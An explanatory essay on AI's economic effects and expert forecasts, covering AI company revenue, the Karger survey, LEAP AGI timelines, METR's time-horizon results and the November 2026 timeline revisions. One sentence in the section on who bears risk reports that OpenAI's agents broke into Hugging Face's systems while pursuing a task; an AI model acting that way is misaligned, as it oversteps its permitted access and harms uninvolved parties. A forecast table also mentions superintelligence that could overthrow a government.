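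The Stanford figures predate GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.2, so they can't rule out an acceleration since the summer. Surveys generally show more people using AI, but some recent ones show its use at work declining.

### What revenue shows

AI companies' sales figures are more up to date than productivity statistics. Fortune reported in November that Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, twelve times as much as a year earlier. Many of the people and firms paying for its models must find them useful, because they could otherwise cancel their subscriptions.

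Revenue measures what customers pay, which can differ greatly from what they gain. A firm that pays £100,000 for AI agents might save £300,000, or it might save nothing, having bought them because its rivals have them. Anthropic would record the same revenue in both cases. Renewals are better evidence than first purchases because a customer who renews has seen the results. Revenue also leaves out the benefits to people who use AI for free and any harm AI causes.

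Revenue also doesn't show that the business is profitable. Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in the same quarter, and Fortune put its commitments to future spending at about $895 billion, mostly for computing. Those commitments reflect how much its managers expect to sell, and the managers could be wrong.

### Who gains and who bears the risk

In the Swedish trial, the women who risked a missed cancer or a needless recall were also the ones who stood to benefit, which made the trade-off fairly easy to judge. With general-purpose AI, the gains and the risks often fall on different people. Hugging Face had no stake in the task that OpenAI's agents were trying to finish when the agents broke into its systems. Volunteers who maintain free software must sort through AI-generated flaw reports, while the companies that use the software get the repairs. If AI does explain part of the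 gap among young workers, they are losing jobs while employers and customers save money.

Mathematicians are in a similar position. They wrote the papers and libraries that the October results build on, but they could not use the internal model that OpenAI used. The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that mathematicians had not asked for the work. Aaronson finds that objection misguided, but he wants mathematicians to hold AI companies to higher standards and, above all, to press them on the pace of development.

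A sale can therefore benefit both the buyer and the seller while leaving other people worse off. Suppose a firm pays £100 for an agent's work, gains £300 from it and exposes strangers to an expected £50 of damage. Even if the work costs the developer £100, the expected net gain across everyone is £150. If the expected damage were £1,000, the firm and the developer would have the same reasons to go ahead unless they had to pay for the damage.

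## What experts forecast, how they have fared and what divides them

Anyone who weighs AI's gains against its damage over the next few decades has to guess how capable it will become and how much people will use it. The most detailed survey of such guesses is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026). The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the American public.

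The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3 per cent of the invited experts completed it. The economists who did were younger, more often European and less often cited than those who didn't. Karger and colleagues adjusted for experience and continent, which made little difference to the main results, but they couldn't adjust for traits they had no record of, such as prior interest in AI.

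### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents divided 100 per cent among three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. The table gives some examples from each description.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Literature reviews as good as a capable PhD student's | Automated laboratories make rapid advances in solar cells | AI researchers do years of work in months or even days |
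| Freelance programming | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all of the jobs that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |

An ability counted only if AI could do the work as cheaply and reliably as people do today. The scenarios describe what AI can do but do not specify how widely people use it. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical than economists and gave the rapid scenario a 12.6 per cent chance. The public gave it 18.1 per cent.

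### Modest effects, even with rapid progress

The next table shows each group's median forecasts of annual US economic growth, first taking everything into account and then assuming rapid progress. "2030" means the average for 2025 to 2029, and "2050" the average for 2045 to 2049.

| Group | 2030 | 2030, if rapid | 2050 | 2050, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
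| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Growth was already about 2.4 per cent, so economists expect little change overall. Even in the rapid scenario, where AI outperforms people at most mental and physical work, they expect growth like that of the decades after the Second World War. Some other published forecasts are much higher. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) reports estimates of what AI will add to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1 to 30 per cent.

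An extra percentage point of growth is still a lot if it lasts. By the economists' figures, the US economy would be 25 per cent larger in 2050 with rapid progress than in their overall forecast.

Their forecasts for work are less optimistic. About 62 per cent of American adults have a job or are looking for one, and the median economist expects that share to fall to 58.3 per cent by 2050, or to 55.0 per cent with rapid progress. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall in the rapid scenario, or about 10 million jobs, to AI and the rest to ageing and other trends. Yet the economists expect unemployment, which leaves out people who have given up looking, to be only 6 per cent in that scenario, far below Amodei's 10 to 20 per cent.

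The economists expect modest growth mainly because they think people will adopt AI slowly and unevenly, as they did electricity and personal computers. They expect AI to assist with 10 per cent of working hours in 2030, and with only 24 per cent even if progress is rapid. They also mention ageing, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. Karger and colleagues suggest that the survey's website may also have drawn people towards past growth rates by displaying them prominently.

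The medians don't show how uncertain the economists were about the rapid scenario. Taken together, their answers imply about a one in seven chance that fewer than 45 per cent of adults would be working or looking for work in 2050, which would be unprecedented in modern American history.

### Whether economists disagree about AI or about its effects

In 2025 the economist Tom Cunningham argued that the dispute over AI's economic effects is about AI and not about economics. People largely agree on what a very capable AI would do to the economy, he thought, and differ over how soon it will arrive. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting up the spread in the economists' growth forecasts:

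1. Each economist gives a low, a middle and a high forecast, once overall and once for the rapid scenario. The researchers fit a curve to each set of three.
2. From the two curves and the economist's probability of rapid progress, they calculate what the economist must expect from the slow and moderate scenarios combined.
3. They then consider growth rates drawn at random. Each draw picks a scenario (rapid, or slow and moderate combined), then an economist, then a growth rate from that economist's curve for that scenario.
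4. The variance of the draws, meaning their average squared distance from the mean, splits into four parts.

| Part of the variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in the same scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about how likely the scenarios are | 0.3% | 0.3% |

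Most of the spread therefore comes from each economist's uncertainty about their own forecast. For 2030, this uncertainty has a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points of growth, compared with 0.6 points for their disagreement about growth in the same scenario. Their disagreements about growth are overwhelmingly about the effects of a given level of AI. Their different views on how fast AI will progress explain very little of the disagreement, which contradicts Cunningham.

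A second survey supports this. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which questions experts every month, asked a shorter version of the main survey's questions in February 2026. The median economist gave rapid progress a 20 per cent chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but still forecast growth of 2.5 per cent for 2030.

The 0.3 per cent figure is so small because the economists' answers imply that rapid progress would add only about 1 percentage point to growth, and this limits what the result can show about the wider debate. An economist who gives rapid progress a 20 per cent chance instead of 10 per cent therefore expects only 0.1 points more growth. If they all thought rapid progress would add 10 points, the same difference in probabilities would change their forecasts by 1 point. The variance due to differing probabilities would then be 100 times as large, and would exceed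 the variance due to their current disagreement about effects.

Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the most extreme views on AI progress. Cunningham could therefore be right about the argument between economists and people in AI companies who expect explosive growth, even if he is wrong about the economists in this survey.

### Whether broad scenarios hide disagreement about particular gaps

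Each scenario combines research, programming, robotics and several other abilities, but AI doesn't improve at all of them at the same pace. In December 2026, its mathematical research resembles what the rapid scenario describes, while robots lag well behind. Respondents have to choose one scenario, so two who both expect this pattern to continue might choose different ones.

The opposite problem matters more for the decomposition. Suppose two economists both consider the rapid scenario. One imagines AI that still can't judge the quality of its own work, so people have to check everything, and forecasts growth of 3 per cent. The other imagines AI that can judge its own work, and forecasts 6 per cent. They might agree completely about economics, but the calculation counts the difference between their forecasts as disagreement about economic effects.

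The rapid scenario also has no upper limit, so one person may picture AI that barely qualifies while another pictures AI far beyond any human. The calculation also merges the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts a dispute over which of them is more likely as disagreement about effects. This last problem is probably small, because the median economist's growth forecasts for the two scenarios differ by only 0.6 points, which could account for perhaps a point or two of the 16.1 per cent.

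Karger and colleagues concede that such ambiguity could weaken their case against Cunningham, but they doubt the effect is large. They read the respondents' written reasons and found that people who departed from the descriptions mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental work and slower progress in robotics. This offers some reassurance about the gap between mental work and robotics, which is the largest, but less about gaps within mental work, such as taste, judgement and learning on the job, which the scenarios describe in little detail. Asking respondents to forecast growth twice, first assuming that one of these gaps remains and then that it has closed, would show how much that gap matters.

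### When experts expect AGI

LEAP has also asked about dates. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the wave that ran from 20 April to 11 May. It defined AGI as an AI system on sale that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks.
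- It costs no more than five times as much as human labour.

This standard is hard for a jagged system to meet, because falling short in one occupation is enough to fail it. The median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. Superforecasters gave 2047.

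The headline date of 2050 leaves out the 20 per cent chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. When that possibility is included, the typical expert's answers imply roughly a 20 per cent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065.

The panel had raised its forecast of AI's impact since summer 2025. It twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Most individuals' ratings changed by less than one level.

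### A forecast that lasted less than three weeks

Panel members also predicted the longest 80 per cent time horizon (the length of task a model completes four times out of five) that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best published figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for a preview of Claude Mythos.

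Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means doubling about every seven months. That matches the average since 2019, but METR had already estimated that the 50 per cent horizon had been doubling much faster since 2023, every 131 days. At that rate, the forecast for December would have been almost six hours. The experts may have expected a slowdown or relied on an outdated trend.

Part of the miss was due to unlucky timing. Mythos had already attracted attention in April, so the published figure of 1.5 hours understated what existing models could do when the survey opened. Forecasts extrapolated from published scores will be too low whenever testing lags behind new models.

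The panel's longer forecast has probably proved inaccurate too. The median expert expected the 80 per cent horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. In November, the length of task the best models can complete was reported to be doubling every 3.6 months. If the 80 per cent horizon has grown at that rate, it would have passed eight hours about five months after the Mythos result.

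### Where forecasters were too slow and too fast

A single missed forecast proves little, but Epoch AI reviewed a larger set, in which 421 people predicted how AI would develop during 2025. The table shows the figure available when they answered, their median forecast for the end of the year and the actual result.

| Measure | At the start | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research problems (1 = human experts) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
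| Repairing real software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Hacking contests (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Operating a computer (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

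These forecasts were good, given how far scores on the benchmarks rose in a year, though some of the starting figures were already out of date. OpenAI's o3 model had reached 24 per cent on FrontierMath by the time some people answered, which made 40 per cent easier to predict.

The forecasters clearly underestimated how quickly AI would improve at hacking. Some expected companies not to disclose high scores that might alarm people. The forecasters also gave only a 30 per cent chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. They correctly thought OpenAI was more likely than not to raise each of its ratings for cybersecurity and for models acting autonomously.

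Revenue surprised forecasters most. Many expected it to double or triple in a year, but it grew nearly fivefold. The starting figure was several months old, but that explains only part of the error, because even tripling the true rate at the end of 2024, about $6.4 billion, would have given only $19.2 billion.

Most respondents had heard of the survey through AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, and half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Yet even this group underestimated revenue, which shows that enthusiasts do not always overestimate AI's practical success. They did overestimate public concern, expecting more than three times the actual share.

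Forecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risks made larger errors over a longer period. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in the summer of 2025. Superforecasters had given it a 2.3 per cent chance of doing so by 2025, and specialists had given it 8.6 per cent.

Forecasts can also overestimate how fast AI will progress. In early 2025 there were reasonable arguments that models would soon manage eight-hour software tasks half the time. In August, Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, reported that this had not happened and that progress had been about 50 per cent faster than the historical rate. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 4.9 hours in November, and Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. The forecast was therefore wrong by around six months, a small error compared with the tournament's.

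When recent forecasts of what AI can do have been wrong, they have more often predicted progress that was too slow than too fast. There is much less evidence on forecasts of AI's effects, and their record is more mixed. Past accuracy also offers little help in judging who is right about 2040. In Epoch AI's review, people who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 made forecasts for 2025 that were about as accurate as those of people who expected a later date. Someone can predict every benchmark result correctly and still expect AGI to take decades because they think benchmarks measure the wrong things.

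### What changed in November 2026

The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its scenario of very rapid progress, *AI 2027*, revises its forecasts every few months. In spring, its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), published in August, changed little. By then the forecasters had stopped relying only on time horizons, partly because nobody knows what horizon would be long enough to replace a programmer.

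Three months later the forecasts had changed a great deal. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean AI that a company would choose over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In August, even Kokotajlo had given only a 50 per cent chance of this before 2029.

The biggest reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI contributed a speed-up of 1.7 times. Even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings, their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a speed-up that large by November. Cotra (2026) concludes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that a naive extrapolation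 leads to superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the report moved many people towards earlier dates.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes an 11-week investigation in which METR had unusually good access for an outside group, drawing on internal test results, staffing data and interviews with about 15 employees. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of it to AI.

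The size of the acceleration is much less certain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. A milestone four years away at the old pace would arrive in about three and a half years at 1.1 times that pace, two years at double and less than a year and a half at 2.9 times. The evidence also comes mostly from tasks with clear answers, where AI was already strongest.

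Outsiders can't examine much of the evidence either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

Lifland and colleagues used several methods to forecast when the superhuman researcher would arrive, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods share much of their evidence, so their agreement is weaker support than it would be if they were independent. Several depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures, and an error in either would shift the forecasts that rely on it in the same direction. The group published within a week of METR's report and warned that its modelling might contain errors.

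Mathematics also played a large part in Patel's change of mind. Earlier in the year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but AI's success with hard problems persuaded him that AI could soon do much of AI research too. He mentions an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that people could have invented the transformer two years earlier, because others had already worked out important parts of it. An AI that tried enough combinations might find many such missed opportunities.

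### Where Kokotajlo and Erdil part

Patel brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, on 27 November. They agreed on more than Patel expected, including that the world needs a serious plan, but their forecasts still differ. The table also includes Paul Christiano's estimate, from Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026).

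| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow the government | 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down |
| Kokotajlo | AI better than any human expert, after a runaway acceleration | Over 50% before 2029 |
| Erdil | The same | About 20% before 2029 |
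| Patel | AI at least as good as the best experts in every field | By 2030 |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median of 2040 |

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether better software alone could produce a runaway acceleration. Kokotajlo thinks recursive self-improvement would probably continue for a long time even if a company's supply of chips and real-world data stayed about the same. Erdil thinks the evidence for that is too weak.

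How fast AI advances depends on whether each improvement speeds up the next. If the first takes 12 months and each later one takes 30 per cent less time than the one before, ten improvements take just over three years, and the last takes about two weeks. If good ideas get harder to find and each improvement takes 10 per cent longer than the one before, the same ten take almost 16 years.

METR's report is only indirect evidence on this. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, which favours Kokotajlo. But Anthropic's computing power was growing throughout, so we can't tell from its record how far software would improve if computing power were fixed. Erdil's doubt is therefore consistent with every number in the report.

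### Selection, incentives and definitions

Some of the difference between the surveys and the November forecasts comes from timing. Karger and colleagues finished in February and LEAP's AGI question closed in May, before GPT-6 Astra, the autumn's mathematical results and METR's report. The experts could not have considered that evidence, and they might give earlier dates now.

The samples are also selective, because people who find AI momentous are more likely to spend eight hours on a survey about it or to read a newsletter about its progress. Public revisions are even more selective, because someone who read METR's report and changed nothing had little reason to publish a post about it. The November posts are therefore good evidence of what persuaded their authors, but not of how many experts agree with them.

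Incentives are harder to assess. Anthropic supplied the evidence for METR's report and chose what the public could see, shortly after filing to sell shares. Investors might welcome evidence that its AI speeds up research, though such evidence also makes regulation more likely. METR kept the right to disclose the redactions, a useful safeguard that still doesn't let others test its conclusions. But financial interest can't explain the whole pattern. Erdil works for a leading AI company and expects full automation later than Patel expects superintelligence. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, differences between professions were small compared with differences within them.

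Survey respondents also had little to gain from being right. Karger and colleagues paid them for their time and gave prizes for the best written reasons, but nobody can reward an accurate forecast about 2050 until that year.

Forecast dates can differ by decades depending on the definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers with a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. These medians were 13 and 48 years earlier, respectively, than in a survey only a year before, so the size of a revision also depends on the definition. Presenting the same definition differently in a question can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years.

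But definitions can't explain the largest disagreement here. Lifland and colleagues set a standard at least as demanding as LEAP's, since they require AI to beat top experts and LEAP requires it to beat good professionals. A stricter standard should be met later, yet they put the chance of meeting theirs before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent, while the LEAP experts' answers imply a chance of about 20 per cent of meeting LEAP's by 2039. LEAP's conditions on cost and on agreement among the panel might delay its date by a few years, but probably not by more than a decade.

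The remaining disagreement is largely about jaggedness. In an earlier podcast, described in *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast*, Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to transform the economy, while his colleague Matthew Barnett expected 10 to 15. They disagreed about how to interpret AI's uneven development, particularly whether acting capably in the world is much harder than specialised skill. Erdil's current median of 2040 for full automation is much closer to Barnett's old range, although the milestones aren't identical. He still gives more weight to AI's weaknesses than Kokotajlo does. Kokotajlo expects them, including AI's need for far more data than people, to "melt away relatively quickly" once AI does the research.
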